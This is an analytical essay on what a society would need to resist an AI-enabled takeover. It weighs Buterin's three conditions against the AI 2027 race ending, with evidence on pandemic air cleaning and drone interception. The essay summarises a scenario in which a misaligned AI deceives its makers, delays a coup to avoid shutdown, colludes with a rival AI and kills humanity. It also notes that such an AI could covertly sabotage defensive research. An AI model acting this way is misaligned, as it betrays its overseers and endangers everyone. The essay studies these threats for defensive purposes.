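# What a society would need to resist an AI-enabled military takeover

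## The takeover scenario and the three conditions for resisting it

An AI-enabled military takeover is the seizure by force of lasting control over a country or the whole world, with AI systems playing the decisive role. Nobody has carried one out, so arguments about how to resist one depend on assumptions about what an attacker could do. Evidence exists only for parts of the problem, such as how far clean indoor air slows an epidemic or what it costs to shoot down a drone. In July 2025 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the blockchain platform Ethereum, argued that a defence against even a superintelligent AI, one much better than the best human at every cognitive task, would rest on three conditions. He was responding to a scenario, published three months earlier, that ends with the death of nearly everyone.

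The attacker in such a takeover could be a misaligned AI, one that pursues goals its developers and users did not intend. It could also be a small group of people who use AI systems in place of the soldiers and officials whose cooperation a coup would otherwise require. A separate literature on AI-enabled coups covers this second danger. Much of the defence is the same in both cases, since an air filter works the same whoever released the pathogen. But the attacker's identity affects the choice of weapon. A human junta would be exposed to a pathogen like everyone else and presumably wants a living population to rule, so it has less use for a plague that kills indiscriminately.

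### The race ending of *AI 2027*

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025) narrates the arrival of superintelligence at a fictional American company called OpenBrain. Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher, and the group drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people. When they published, they considered 2027 the most likely year for human-level AI, though their median estimates were somewhat later. They regard the story after 2026 as much less certain than what comes before. The story has two endings, "slowdown" and "race". In the "slowdown" ending, humans keep control, but only a small committee of company leaders and government officials holds it. Buterin disputes the "race" ending.

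The story branches in the autumn of 2027. OpenBrain's researchers find signs that their newest system, Agent-4, is working against them, but a Chinese rival is only two months behind, and the committee in charge votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs its successor, Agent-5, to serve Agent-4's goals. By the end of the year, Agent-5 is advising members of Congress, cabinet officials and military leaders. It could plausibly attempt an open coup, but it holds back because the humans could probably still switch it off.

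Over the following two years, Agent-5 acquires the means to use force. In 2028 it convinces the American military that China is building terrifying new weapons, while the leading Chinese AI tells Beijing the same about the United States. Both governments open special economic zones in which an AI acts as central planner, and by the end of the year the zones produce a million new robots a month. This robot economy would double in size in about a year on its own, and trade with the human economy makes it double faster. Most of the new capacity goes into building more capacity, but some goes into weapons, including insect-sized drones that can poison soldiers before anyone notices them.

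In 2029 the two countries agree to end the arms build-up and replace their AIs with a jointly designed successor, Consensus-1, which is supposed to want both nations to flourish. The agreement is really a bargain between the two misaligned AIs, and Consensus-1 inherits their goals and has no rival. It waits unusually long to act because it prioritizes reliable success and its odds improve as it grows. In early 2030 it runs out of room in the zones and spends about three months covering prairies and icecaps with factories and solar panels. In mid-2030 it releases a dozen slow-acting pathogens in major cities, lets them infect almost everyone without symptoms, and triggers them with a chemical spray. Most people die within hours, and drones kill the survivors in bunkers and submarines.

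In this account, Consensus-1 attacks only after it has captured governments and the press and runs most of the world's industry. By then, hardly anyone is inclined to resist. Buterin mostly grants the earlier steps for the sake of argument and disputes the last one.

### Buterin's reply

In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin (2025) objects that Kokotajlo et al.'s scenario gives the leading AI enormous economic and destructive capabilities while leaving the rest of the world with roughly the defences it had before. Yet the same scenario includes cures for cancer and ageing by 2029. He argues that if the strongest AI can turn forests and fields into factories by 2030, the second-strongest can surely fit the world's buildings with sensors, lamps and air filters by the same year. He sets aside when superintelligence will arrive and whether it is dangerous by default, though he expects it later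 than 2027 and thinks more time strengthens his case.

Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, a copy of the essay with his comments, sees no contradiction. The published story leaves the point open, but as he imagines it, the leading AI companies spend 2028 buying, partnering with or crushing their competitors. The marvellous technologies do appear, nearly all of them from the two leading AIs and their derivatives. In this version, there is no second-strongest AI on humanity's side to install the filters. Kokotajlo and Buterin therefore disagree more about who would be in a position to build the defences than about which defences are technically possible.

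Buterin's three conditions come up when he considers an attacker that combines disease with other weapons. The countermeasures he has in mind, above all the collective ones that would save more than "a small community of hobbyists", depend on the following:

1. Localized authorities, human or AI, run the world's physical security, including protection against disease and drones, and these authorities are "not all puppets of Consensus-1".
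2. Consensus-1 cannot hack the defences of all the other countries, cities or other security zones and "zero them out immediately".
3. Consensus-1 does not control the world's flow of information to the point that "nobody wants to do the work to try to defend themselves".

A localized authority here means any city, regional or national body that runs its own security and does not answer to a single centre. Buterin thinks local command "could go both ways", depending on choices governments make over the next few years. He discusses hacking and persuasion in more detail because he believes pessimists think defending against either is hopeless.

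One condition requires only that the authorities not *all* be puppets, and another only that the attacker be unable to disable *every* defence *immediately*. Both would still be met, as worded, if an attacker subverted half the world's police forces or broke into most networks over several months. Buterin presents the three conditions as necessary for the countermeasures to work, but he does not claim that meeting them guarantees survival.

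"Not all puppets" also has a problem that Lukas Finnveden, another AI researcher, pointed out in the discussion under Kokotajlo's post. A government might buy AI for different military units from different companies, so that no single system commanded all of them. But even AIs with entirely separate histories could each turn out misaligned, and might then agree to overthrow humanity and divide what they gained. Tom Davidson, who studies AI-enabled coups, asked why they would bargain with one another when they could bargain with people, since a single faction that sided with humans could expose the rest. Finnveden granted that such deals were worth offering but doubted that humans would credibly offer large enough shares of future resources. The local-command condition therefore requires at least some of the authorities to have goals that set them against the attacker, which different names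 and suppliers do not guarantee.

### Defence in many hands

All three conditions depend on many parties having good defensive technology. A city cannot run its own protection against engineered disease if only the attacker's factories make the sensors. Software developers need bug-finding tools about as good as an attacker's to find the flaws in their code first. A minister who wants to check what a persuasive AI has told her needs another AI that works for her. Buterin concludes in *My response to AI 2027* that defence is unrealistic in exactly the worlds where one actor gets very far ahead and nobody else even roughly keeps up.

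He had already explained why that might happen in a 2024 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers-advice organisation. Suppose that one AI is twice as capable as its nearest rival. If both grow tenfold in a year, the leader is still twice as capable. But if greater capability also speeds up growth, the leader grows faster and the ratio widens. The worst case is a sudden jump, such as an algorithmic discovery that the leader makes first and uses to find all the other possible improvements before anyone else. He therefore thought that a world of many similarly strong AIs might be very unstable, even though it looks healthy by the standards of ordinary political theory. His reply to *AI 2027* depends on that world lasting long enough to build its defences.

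Kokotajlo added that an AI in charge of research could covertly hinder the defence. It could fund conspicuous protective projects while leaving out, or doing badly, the few that would thwart it. Davidson was more hopeful and suggested that employees who feared for their lives could ask the AI for the 50 most promising defensive projects, have human experts compile a separate list, and treat a glaring omission as a sign of bad faith. He admitted that the company in the story probably would not do this. Kokotajlo replied that even suspicious employees would struggle to tell a malicious AI from one whose priorities differed slightly from theirs, and so would never reach enough agreement to shut it down. Davidson's test seems workable where the staff already distrust the system, but in the race ending the leadership has decided to trust it.

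The programme behind Buterin's position is older than the dispute. As Fortune (2023) reported, he published a 10,000-word essay called "My techno-optimism" in response to a manifesto by the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen. One of its core ideas was d/acc, which Buterin's *d/acc* (2025) spells out as "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means choosing which technologies to speed up, and the ones he would choose improve people's ability to protect themselves without handing more power to a central authority. He sorts them into four fields:

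- physical defence, against things like tanks and drones
- biological defence, against disease
- cyber defence, against break-ins to computers
- information defence, against fraud, manipulation and falsehood

The fields match the three conditions fairly well. Local authorities would run the physical and biological defences, cyber defence would keep an attacker from switching them off, and information defence would keep people willing to use them.

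The aim of d/acc is to shift the offence-defence balance, which is how much an attacker must spend to overcome a given amount of spending on defence. Suppose an attacker must spend three dollars to overcome each dollar of defence. A city that spends $1 billion can then hold off any enemy with less than $3 billion. An enemy with $10 billion still gets through, even though the balance favours the defender. The balance can also differ between fields, and strength in one field does not obviously make up for weakness in another. For example, securing computers against hackers does not protect people from a respiratory virus.

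Buterin links defence to decentralization with a political argument. Small, free communities can look after themselves where defence is easy, and his standard example is Switzerland. Where defence is hard, he expects a period of war of all against all and eventually rule by the strongest. He thinks dropping any part of the programme would be a mistake. In his view, decentralized technology without the emphasis on defence leaves a constant risk of catastrophe, or of somebody who poses as a protector and stays in power permanently. Centralizing control for safety fails when the centre is itself the source of danger. Slowing technology down has serious drawbacks and rewards whoever cheats.

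He takes especially seriously the objection that a programme of building filters, vaccines and secure chips might suit a world with 50 years to prepare, but human-level AI may be three years away and superintelligence another three. In *d/acc*, he responded by accepting some slowing of AI development. He supports legal liability for the harm that AI systems cause. If that proved too weak, he would want the means to cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99 per cent for one or two years at a critical moment.

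Kokotajlo has a different reservation about Buterin's preference to "armor the sheep" rather than "hunt down all the wolves". He agrees that protecting potential victims is better where possible, but argues that societies deal with murder mainly by catching murderers, because nobody could make every person impossible to kill. He thinks superintelligence is a similar problem. For him, the priority is that people can trust whichever AIs are strongest at each moment, though a weaker, misaligned AI might be tolerable.

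### Weak and strong success

Whether the three conditions are worth pursuing depends on what counts as success. Kokotajlo usefully distinguished weak success, where the attacker cannot win by a single sudden strike, from strong success, where the attacker cannot win the war at all. A country could achieve weak success, with its people alive and its networks running after the first day, and still lose over the following year. Kokotajlo accepted Buterin's claim about the conditions for weak success but rejected it for strong success. He gave the example of a France that no one has hacked but that still faces a far larger army of robots.

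Buterin hoped only to deter an attack. If an attack were likely to fail even in part, an AI that already held a powerful position would have a strong reason not to try. He wrote that a full biological war against an AI would be extremely dangerous whatever people did, and he called both his arguments and the scenario they answered speculative. Kokotajlo conceded that real events would probably be messier than the strike in the story, which he and his co-authors had kept simple partly to save words. He still thought the outlook would be grim once a deceptive superintelligence had won the trust of its makers and the American government.

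The race ending gives deterrence some support, since Agent-5 passes up a coup in 2027 because it fears that someone will shut it down. Consensus-1 is similarly cautious and waits until it controls most of the world's industry. But an attacker deterred one year can try again the next, and its odds of success will soon improve if its factories double in number every year while the defenders' do not.

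## Physical security against engineered disease

Engineered pathogens cause most of the deaths in the race ending, and Buterin's most detailed argument is about how to stop them. An outbreak grows only if each infected person infects more than one other on average. This average is called the reproduction number, written R0 for a population with no immunity or precautions and R once people protect themselves. A society can therefore stop an outbreak with several imperfect defenses, provided that together they bring R below 1.

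In *My response to AI 2027*, Buterin estimates that measures already under development could cut transmission by a factor of 10 to 20. He roughly attributes a factor of 4 to better air, 3 to infected people learning immediately that they need to quarantine, and 1.5 to even a crude boost to the immune defences of the airways, which multiply to 18. He thinks this would stop every existing airborne disease from spreading, even measles, and that much larger cuts are possible in theory.

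### Cleaning the air

People who share a room breathe in particles that others have breathed out. Ventilation dilutes those particles with outdoor air, filters trap them, and ultraviolet light damages the pathogens so they can no longer infect anyone. *Managing infectious aerosols to counter engineered pandemics* (Lerner, Mainelis and colleagues, 2025) compares the methods by their "equivalent air changes". A device provides five equivalent air changes an hour if it removes or kills as much pathogen as five roomfuls of clean air would flush out in that time.

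We can use this measure to check Buterin's factor of 4. In a room where the air mixes well, the concentration of live pathogen is inversely proportional to the total number of air changes an hour. Hosseini Narouei, Tang and colleagues (2025) tested ultraviolet lamps in a small conference room with 1.3 air changes an hour (*Effects of germicidal far-UVC on ozone and particulate matter*). Cutting the concentration there to a quarter would take 5.2, so filters or lamps would have to add about 3.9. (The true figure is a little higher, because some of the pathogen settles or dies on its own.) According to Lerner and colleagues, a typical portable air cleaner provides 10 in a room 15 feet square, so a factor of 4 is not physically demanding.

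Cleaning indoor air need not be expensive. A home-made cleaner, a box fan taped to one or more filters, costs less than $100 to build and perhaps $90 a year to run. Ultraviolet lamps that shine across the upper part of a room cost $900 to $1,600 each, or about $300 a year all told when bought in bulk. Their 254-nanometre light burns skin and eyes, so they need high ceilings and enough air movement to carry pathogens up into the beam. In hospital rooms, they have killed tuberculosis bacteria at a rate equal to 24 air changes an hour. A vapour of triethylene glycol, a chemical used in theatrical fog, is cheaper still, but few studies have tested how people tolerate breathing it for long periods.

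Far-ultraviolet light, or far-UVC, has a wavelength of 222 nanometres and barely penetrates living cells in the skin and eyes, so lamps can shine directly on an occupied room. In a test chamber, the lamps killed airborne bacteria at a rate equal to 35 air changes an hour under a cautious exposure limit and 184 under a looser one. But Lerner and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that treating 1,000 square feet costs $10,000 to $20,000 a year. They also found only one long-term study of human safety, which followed six ophthalmologists for a year. The lamps also generate ozone, so they need good ventilation or filters.

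All these figures describe only what happens to pathogens in the air. Three recent trials in care homes tested whether fewer people fall ill, and their results were much less encouraging.

The largest trial tested portable air filters. University of Bristol's *Portable air filters don't cut infection rates in care homes* reported in July 2026 that researchers had randomly assigned 91 English care homes, with 1,158 participating residents, to run the filters for a winter or go without. The filters made no difference to respiratory infections, hospital admissions or staff sickness. The university described compliance as high, but CIDRAP News' *Can air purifiers prevent flu and COVID-19 in nursing homes?* reported that the researchers' own paper acknowledged low adherence and counted a home as compliant if its filters ran at least 20 per cent of the time. Staff mostly used the lowest setting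 because of the noise. Two outside scientists independently calculated that the filters supplied only one or two air changes an hour, compared with the five that American health officials recommend.

This trial provides useful evidence about portable machines left in the care of busy people, which is how many buildings would have to use them, but little about what strong filtration could do. Lerner and colleagues argue more generally that equipment that protects against a surprise attack has to run every day for years beforehand, so it must be cheap, quiet and hard to misuse as well as effective.

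*Germicidal UV Light and Incidence of Acute Respiratory Infection in Long-Term Care* (Shoubridge, Brass and colleagues, July 2025) reports a trial of ultraviolet appliances in the common areas of four Australian care homes. The researchers divided each home into two zones and alternated which zone had the appliances switched on, over seven cycles. The infection rate was 9 per cent lower with the appliances on, a difference that chance could easily explain. An unplanned later analysis found a statistically significant 12.2 per cent reduction in infections. The main estimate's margin of error extended to a reduction of at most 23 per cent, or a factor of 1.3.

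The trial left out bedrooms, so the appliances may have worked well but only in rooms where residents caught few of their infections, or they may have worked poorly everywhere. Pandemic restrictions kept the researchers from collecting air samples that might have shown which. Michael Klompas, a Harvard medical researcher, concluded in a commentary quoted by Facilities Dive that the data on air cleaning so far "show a limited impact on preventing infections".

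The best recent result, from Denmark, is also the least reliable. *The potential effectiveness of far-UVC (222 nm) in preventing infections* (Kristensen, Mogensen and colleagues, 2026) compared two homes fitted with far-UVC lamps with ten homes without them. The home with lamps only in its common rooms had 88 per cent fewer infections requiring hospital treatment, while the home that also had them in residents' bedrooms had only 31 per cent fewer. If the lamps were responsible, the home with more of them should presumably have done better. Pooling the two homes gives a reduction of 60 per cent, but the margin of error includes no effect. The researchers did not assign homes at random, adjusted only for age and counted urinary infections, many of which are not airborne. One of the paper's listed affiliations is the company that makes the lamps. The researchers call the results preliminary.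 A randomized trial of far-UVC that compares respiratory infections over three years, described in a protocol by Nix and colleagues, would be much stronger evidence.

In an older study of a tuberculosis outbreak at a university, raising ventilation to 14 or 15 air changes an hour was associated with a 97 per cent fall in infections among close contacts. Early experiments with upper-room ultraviolet light in schools reduced measles, but later ones failed to repeat the result. One explanation reported by Lerner and colleagues, and relevant to Buterin's argument, is that the children in the later experiments were infecting one another elsewhere, such as on school buses.

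### Masks, tests, sequencing and vaccines

A respirator, a mask that seals against the face, filters the air just before the wearer inhales it. It therefore works on a bus, outdoors and at close range, where a room air cleaner does little. *The four pillars*, a 2025 essay on defences against engineered pathogens, lists protective equipment alongside hardened buildings, early detection and rapid medical countermeasures. Nobody needs to identify the pathogen before using a mask. But few people will wear one all day for years in case of an attack, so they need a warning to know when to put it on. Lerner and colleagues expect that asking people to wear masks constantly would damage education, the economy and mental health. RAND, an American research institute, still wants researchers to answer "basic questions" about how well protective equipment performs.

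For an individual, the warning could come from a rapid test. Buterin imagines passive sensors that detect an infection within hours and prompt the person to stay at home. To cut transmission by his factor of 3, no more than a third of the infections each person would otherwise cause can happen before the warning or despite it. In *d/acc*, he describes a pandemic in 2042 that fades away when 60 per cent of people put on a mask if a pocket tester detects the virus in the air and stay at home if they test positive. If 60 per cent of infected people infected nobody and the rest carried on as before, transmission would fall by a factor of 2.5, and masks on healthy people would have to provide the rest of the reduction.

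The sensors Buterin has in mind differ from the tests that clinics use now. CIDRAP News' *Point-of-care respiratory virus testing in nursing homes could prevent hospital transfers* covers a randomized trial in 20 Toronto nursing homes during the 2024–25 season, which compared homes that had their own PCR machines with homes that relied on the usual arrangements. Fewer hospital transfers would benefit residents, but the number of transfers does not measure how many infections a quicker quarantine prevents. PCR also copies a genetic sequence that the test's designers chose in advance, so it cannot find a virus that nobody has described.

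Metagenomic sequencing can detect a pathogen that nobody has identified, because it reads whatever genetic material a sample contains. Analysts can then look for sequences that become more common from one day to the next, without knowing what they belong to. A new pathogen would make up a tiny share of the genetic material in sewage, so finding it requires sequencing an enormous number of fragments. RAND has proposed sequencing 145 billion short fragments a day from aircraft wastewater at ten major international airports, plus 16 million longer fragments from the nasal swabs of 10,000 volunteers. If one volunteer in 1,000 carried the pathogen, about ten of the swabs would contain it. RAND's figures are a recommended scale, not a measured detection rate.

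The last layer is the immune system. Buterin's factor of 1.5 refers to a general strengthening of the airways' defences, whatever the pathogen. He treats vaccines as a further measure. In the 2042 story, scientists identify the virus's sequence, and within weeks anyone can download open-source instructions for making a vaccine with equipment in any modern medical facility. A city could then protect its people without waiting for a foreign government or manufacturer. This is a vision of what biotechnology might achieve, but Lerner and colleagues think engineered viruses would probably evade both existing vaccines and any that scientists could develop quickly.

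A good vaccine would be worth far more than 1.5, though. Lerner and colleagues cite a simulation of measles spreading through schools in which unvaccinated pupils protected by the strongest combination of conventional filters, ventilation and portable cleaners still faced 30 times the risk of vaccinated pupils in ordinary classrooms. In the simulation, upgrading a school's central filters alone reduced the risk by only 28 to 33 per cent.

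### Testing the factor of 18

Measles has an R0 of about 12 to 18. If Buterin's three factors together cut transmission by a factor of 18, R would fall to between 0.67 and 1.0, which would stop measles except at the very top of that range, where case numbers would hold steady. If they cut it by a factor of 10, the low end of his estimate, R would be 1.2 to 1.8 and measles would keep spreading. His claim about measles therefore holds only if the true reduction is in the upper part of his range.

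It also assumes that the defences are everywhere. Let c be the share of transmission that takes place where the defences operate, and k the factor by which they cut it. The uncovered share, 1 − c, continues as before, and the covered share shrinks from c to c/k. So

R = R0 × [(1 − c) + c/k]

If a disease has an R0 of 12 and 90 per cent of people have defences that cut transmission by a factor of 18, R is 12 × (0.10 + 0.05), or 1.8. Even perfect defences at that coverage would leave R at 1.2, because the uncovered tenth is enough to keep the outbreak growing. If defences cut transmission 18-fold, coverage has to exceed about 97 per cent to stop the outbreak. For a disease with an R0 of 3, roughly that of the original coronavirus strain, 71 per cent is enough.

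The table shows the coverage needed for an outbreak to shrink.

| R0 | Cut of 5 | Cut of 10 | Cut of 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 83% | 74% | 71% |
| 6 | impossible | 93% | 88% |
| 12 | impossible | impossible | 97% |
| 18 | impossible | impossible | impossible (R is 1 at full coverage) |

Replacing Buterin's factor of 4 for air with the 1.1 implied by the Australian trial, while keeping his other two factors, gives a total cut of roughly 5. The pooled Danish result would imply 2.5 for air and about 11 in total. Both substitutions are crude, because the number of infections in a care home depends partly on how often staff and visitors bring a disease in and so does not translate directly into a reproduction number. Still, the randomized evidence does not support a factor of 4 for the equipment as people have actually used it, and the laboratory evidence suggests that much stronger equipment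 could do far better.

Coverage of 97 per cent seems very hard to reach because it would have to include homes, where families eat and sleep close together, as well as buses, bars and crowded kindergartens. Lerner and colleagues note that portable cleaners may not prevent spread at all where people infect one another at close range. Multiplying the layers' effects also works best when the layers have gaps in different places. If the households without filters also ignore test results, a disease can spread among them at nearly its original rate, whatever the national average. By contrast, Buterin's case is quite strong for something like the original coronavirus. Even a total fivefold reduction would be enough if it applied to five-sixths of transmission.

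### What the reproduction number leaves out

Buterin's claim covers only "presently-existing airborne diseases", and an attacker might design one that is more contagious than measles. R also excludes the people whom a release infects directly. In *AI 2027*, Consensus-1 releases its pathogens in major cities, so the outbreak begins with a very large number of cases. If R is two-thirds, each initial infection leads to an average of 3 infections in total, including itself (1 + 2/3 + 4/9 and so on). For any R below 1, the total is the initial number divided by 1 − R. A release that directly infected 10 million people would therefore lead to 30 million infections before the outbreak died out, or 100 million if R were 0.9. Clean indoor air would reduce the initial number somewhat, since filters remove particles from any source, but it would not protect people who breathe in the pathogen outdoors.

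Slow-acting diseases weaken the factor of 3 in particular. GCSP's *Securing Civilisation Against Catastrophic Pandemics* (2023), from a Geneva security-policy institute, distinguishes "Wildfire" pandemics, which are so lethal and contagious that essential services break down, from "Stealth" pandemics, which spread widely before anyone notices. If nobody knows there is anything to test for, nobody quarantines. Buterin's remaining factors multiply to 6, so a disease with an R0 of 12 would have an R of 2 even with full coverage.

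Buterin proposes sequencing, which he thinks would raise the alarm even if the attacker released several agents that were dangerous only in combination. Sequencing is a good way to detect an attack that spreads unnoticed, like the one in *AI 2027*, provided that somebody trustworthy runs the sequencers. It helps less with people who are already infected when the alarm is raised. *Securing Civilization Against Catastrophic Pandemics*, an online summary of the GCSP paper, therefore lists cures as well as early warning. It also lists "credibility", meaning experts who can assess a threat and persuade others to act before many people are visibly ill.

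Buterin concedes that his biological argument does not cover mirror life, meaning organisms built from mirror images of the molecules that existing life uses. Immune systems might fail to recognize such organisms. A mirror bacterium that could live in soil or water might also infect people without spreading from person to person, in which case bringing R below 1 would not end the danger. Buterin replies that mirror life could not deliver a sudden, clean victory and that the defence against it is intuitively clearer, but he does not explain what that defence would be.

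Finally, only equipment running on the day of the release counts towards c. Lerner and colleagues think that widespread adoption of far-UVC and glycol vapour, even just in places people visit briefly, could take years. Buterin expects a much faster roll-out, but that depends on the defenders' AI keeping up with the attacker's.

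## Physical security against drones and robots

In the race ending of *AI 2027*, drones kill the people who survive the plague. Buterin's first condition is that local authorities run protection against drones as well as disease, but *My response to AI 2027* gives little detail on how. The best evidence on defending against drones comes from two current wars. Russia launches thousands of attack drones a month at Ukraine, and Iran fired drones and missiles at the Gulf states after the United States and Israel attacked it in February 2026.

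Most of the long-range drones in both wars are Shaheds, an Iranian design that Russia also builds. A standard Shahed weighs about 200 kg, flies at roughly 180 km/h and crashes into its target with a 50 kg warhead. To stop a raid, defenders have to detect the drones, identify them, decide what to fire, hit them, and reload before the next wave.

### Detecting, identifying and deciding

Defenders use radar, microphones and cameras to detect drones, and software merges the readings into a single picture of the sky. *Unpacking Iran's Drone Campaign in the Gulf* (2026), an analysis from the Washington think tank CSIS, argues that this picture is as important as the interceptors.

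Defenders must detect faster drones from farther away. *Low cost, high stakes* (Harding, 2026) puts the range of the Sting, Ukraine's best-known interceptor drone, at up to 25 km. Its maker says it now flies at about 280 km/h (UNIAN, *Висока швидкість виявилася недоліком для зенітних дронів*), so it needs a little over five minutes to cover that distance. A Shahed travels 16 km in the same time, so to intercept it at the Sting's full range, the crew must launch while the Shahed is still 41 km away. For a jet-powered drone flying at 500 km/h, they must launch when it is about 70 km away.

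Radars are also targets. *Fences Not F-35s* (Roberts, 2026) describes Iranian strikes on early-warning radars in Qatar, Jordan and the United Arab Emirates. As radar coverage thinned, the defenders fired more interceptors at each incoming weapon and used up their stocks faster.

Air defence crews who misidentify a target may fire at friends or waste ammunition on decoys. Kuwait's air defences shot down three American F-15E fighters after mistaking them for hostile aircraft. Anokhin (2026), in *December 2025 Updated Analysis of Russian Shahed-type UAVs Deployment Against Ukraine*, counted 5,131 launches that month, of which only 3,065 were strike drones. Defenders who could not tell strike drones from decoys would have used two-fifths of their interceptors on decoys.

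Deciding how to respond to an attack mostly means keeping expensive missiles for the targets that need them. Ukrainian advisers said Gulf crews fired "thoughtlessly" in the first days of the war and used several of their best missiles on drones that nobody had classified. But careful decisions take time, and faster Russian drones can cut the reaction time of Ukraine's mobile gun crews from about a minute to as little as six seconds (Katola, 2026, *Ukraine's new interceptor drone moves toward mass production after first kills*). That leaves almost no time to consult a commander, so defenders will be tempted to let software decide. A software error could then lead to an airliner being shot down before anyone intervened.

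### Ways of stopping a drone

The table compares the main methods. The ranges for guns, missiles, lasers and microwaves are only orders of magnitude.

| Method | Range | Cost per shot | Rate of fire | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nets and cables | At the target | None until they need repair | Always in place | Protect only selected points |
| Jamming | Kilometres, depending on power | Almost nothing | Affects many drones at once | Fails against drones that need no radio signal |
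| Guns | A few kilometres | A few dollars to about €4,000 | Hundreds of rounds a minute, at one target | Short reach |
| Interceptor drones | Up to 25 km | About $2,000 to $4,000 | One interceptor per attempt | Too slow for many jet drones |
| Patriot missiles | Tens of kilometres | About $4 million | Several in quick succession, then a reload | Price and slow production |
| Lasers | A few kilometres | Mainly electricity | One target at a time, for seconds each | Cloud, dust and smoke |
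| Microwaves | Often a kilometre or less | Mainly electricity | Many drones at once | Short reach; shielding |

Some of the most useful equipment is old. The Gepard, a German anti-aircraft gun that entered service in 1976, has a reputation among Ukrainian experts as the best weapon against Shahed drones. Its modern successors fire shells that burst ahead of the drone and fill its path with tungsten pellets. However, almost no spare Gepards remain, and the successors are barely in production. A cheaper option is to put a computerized sight costing $10,000 to $15,000 on a machine gun an army already owns. Helicopter crews can also shoot down Shaheds with ordinary machine guns, and Ukraine's military claims more than 3,000 kills this way.

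Nets work because a Shahed drone cannot detect them. If a cable breaks the drone's propeller or sets off its warhead 15 metres above a pump, the damage is much less than from a direct hit, although fragments still fall. During the Second World War, steel cables hanging from British balloons stopped over 200 V-1 flying bombs. Roberts recommends nets for parts whose loss would shut down a whole plant, such as the intake pumps of a desalination works, because nobody could cover an entire industrial site.

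Lasers and microwave weapons look attractive because they do not run out of ammunition. A laser can fire repeatedly while it has power, according to American officials quoted by Fox News, but it must hold its beam on one drone long enough to burn through a vital part. Microwave weapons disrupt or damage electronics across a wider area, so they should suit swarms better. Neither has a public combat record comparable to that of guns or interceptor drones.

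Jamming, by contrast, has a long record of use, but its future effectiveness is doubtful. A jammer drowns out the satellite signals a drone uses to find its position, or the radio link to its operator. In large attacks on Ukraine, jamming has deflected roughly 40 per cent of Shaheds at almost no cost per drone. But Russia now controls some drones through fibre-optic cables, which carry no radio signal to jam, and equips others to navigate by comparing camera images of the ground with stored ones. A drone that can navigate, recognize its target and choose its route on board needs no outside signal after launch. An attacker with very capable AI would presumably build all its drones this way.

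Autonomy would help defenders too. Most interceptor drones have a human pilot and a radio link, so jamming aimed at a Shahed attack drone can disable the interceptor chasing it. Onboard software that recognizes the target would remove that problem.

### The cost-exchange ratio

The cost-exchange ratio is the cost of stopping a weapon divided by the cost of the weapon. When the ratio is below 1, the defender spends less than the attacker. Since some shots miss, the cost of stopping a drone is the price of one shot multiplied by the average number of shots needed. An interceptor that hits 60 per cent of the time needs 1/0.6, or 1.67, shots on average.

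Ukrainian officials cited by CSIS report a success rate above 60 per cent, and Harding puts the Sting's price at $2,100. Military Times' *Iran war has cost $38 billion, depleted two-thirds of US missile interceptors* (2026) reports the Congressional Budget Office's estimate that a Patriot costs $4 million. The table compares these and other prices with the $35,000 cost of a Shahed.

| Means of stopping one Shahed | Cost | Ratio |
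|---|---|---|
| Sting at 60% success | $3,500 | 0.1 |
| Modern 35 mm gun, one engagement | about €4,000 | about 0.1 |
| Guided 70 mm rocket, one shot | $22,000 | 0.6 |
| Air-to-air missile, one shot | up to $1 million | up to 29 |
| Patriot, one shot | $4 million | 114 |
| Patriot, two shots | $8 million | 229 |

The ratio therefore differs by a factor of more than 2,000 between the best and worst ways of stopping the same drone. The Gulf states' actual ratio lies somewhere between. Anews' *Cost asymmetry in Gulf air defense exposes long-term sustainability risks* (2026) cites an estimate by the Turkish news agency Anadolu that the UAE spent $15 to $35 for every dollar Iran spent on drones. The agency's own totals give a range of $9 to $70, depending on which prices one pairs. El Cronista's *A $4 million missile to stop a $35,000 drone* says American forces probably fired few, if any, Patriots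 at drones and relied on air-to-air missiles.

Firing an interceptor that costs far more than the drone it destroys can still be worthwhile. Jeremy Binnie, a missile expert at the defence-intelligence company Janes, told Harding that the cost of an interceptor has to be weighed against what the drone would otherwise destroy. A $4 million missile is worth firing if it saves a hospital, for example. But a defender who has to fire such missiles several hundred times a week will run out of money or missiles, so the ratio of interceptor cost to drone cost matters more in a long war than on the first day.

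### Measured interception rates

Nearly all published interception rates come from the defenders, who have an interest in looking competent. The Ukrainian figures count drones that electronic interference diverted as well as those that crews shot down.

| Period | Reported by | Slower drones | Jet drones | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE, three days to 2 March 2026 | UAE government | – | – | 94% |
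| Ukraine, October 2026 | General Staff | 89% | 66% | 75% |
| Ukraine, 1–10 November 2026 | General Staff | 91% | 83% | 87% |
| Ukraine, 22–28 November 2026 | General Staff | 91% | 77% | 83% |

Hindustan Times' *Gulf States in Race Against Time to Repel Iran's Counterattack* reports that 44 of 689 drones hit the Emirates, which is the basis for the Emirati figure. The Ukrainian rows come from UA.News' *Defense forces shot down more than 4,800 Russian drones in October 2026* (2026), Interfax-Ukraine's *Defense Forces neutralize over 3,000 Russian attack UAVs* and UA.News' *Ukrainian air defense forces shot down 83% of Russian drones*. The October count leaves out decoys while the November counts include them, so part of the apparent improvement in the overall rate comes from this difference in counting.

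Outside monitors give similar numbers, though they presumably rely heavily on the same official reports. Kyiv Dialogue's *Ukraine Air War Monitor Vol. XI* puts the rate for December 2025 at 81 per cent, with 987 drones getting past the defences. CSIS's *Russia's Intense Air Campaign in October* (2025) estimates that 15 to 20 per cent of Shaheds were hitting their targets. Russia's defences do about as well. Militarnyi's *Around 10% of Strike Drones Reach Targets After Penetrating Russian Air Defenses* reports that about 10 per cent of Ukrainian strike drones reach their targets, a figure it attributes to RUSI, a British defence institute whose researchers interviewed Ukrainian officers.

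An attacker can quickly undermine a good defence by changing its drones. Ukraine had raised its interception rate for propeller-driven Shaheds to around 90 per cent when Russia switched to faster, jet-powered models. Launches of these rose from about 450 in June 2026 to 2,850 in August, according to The Straits Times' *Ukraine races to counter Russia's jet-powered drone attacks*. In a July test, many of the interceptors meant to catch them were hard to control above 400 km/h, and some crashed. The makers of the Sting interceptor had earlier reduced its top speed from more than 320 km/h because soldiers wanted it to stay in the air longer. This made sense against drones flying at 180 km/h but left the Sting unable to chase a jet.

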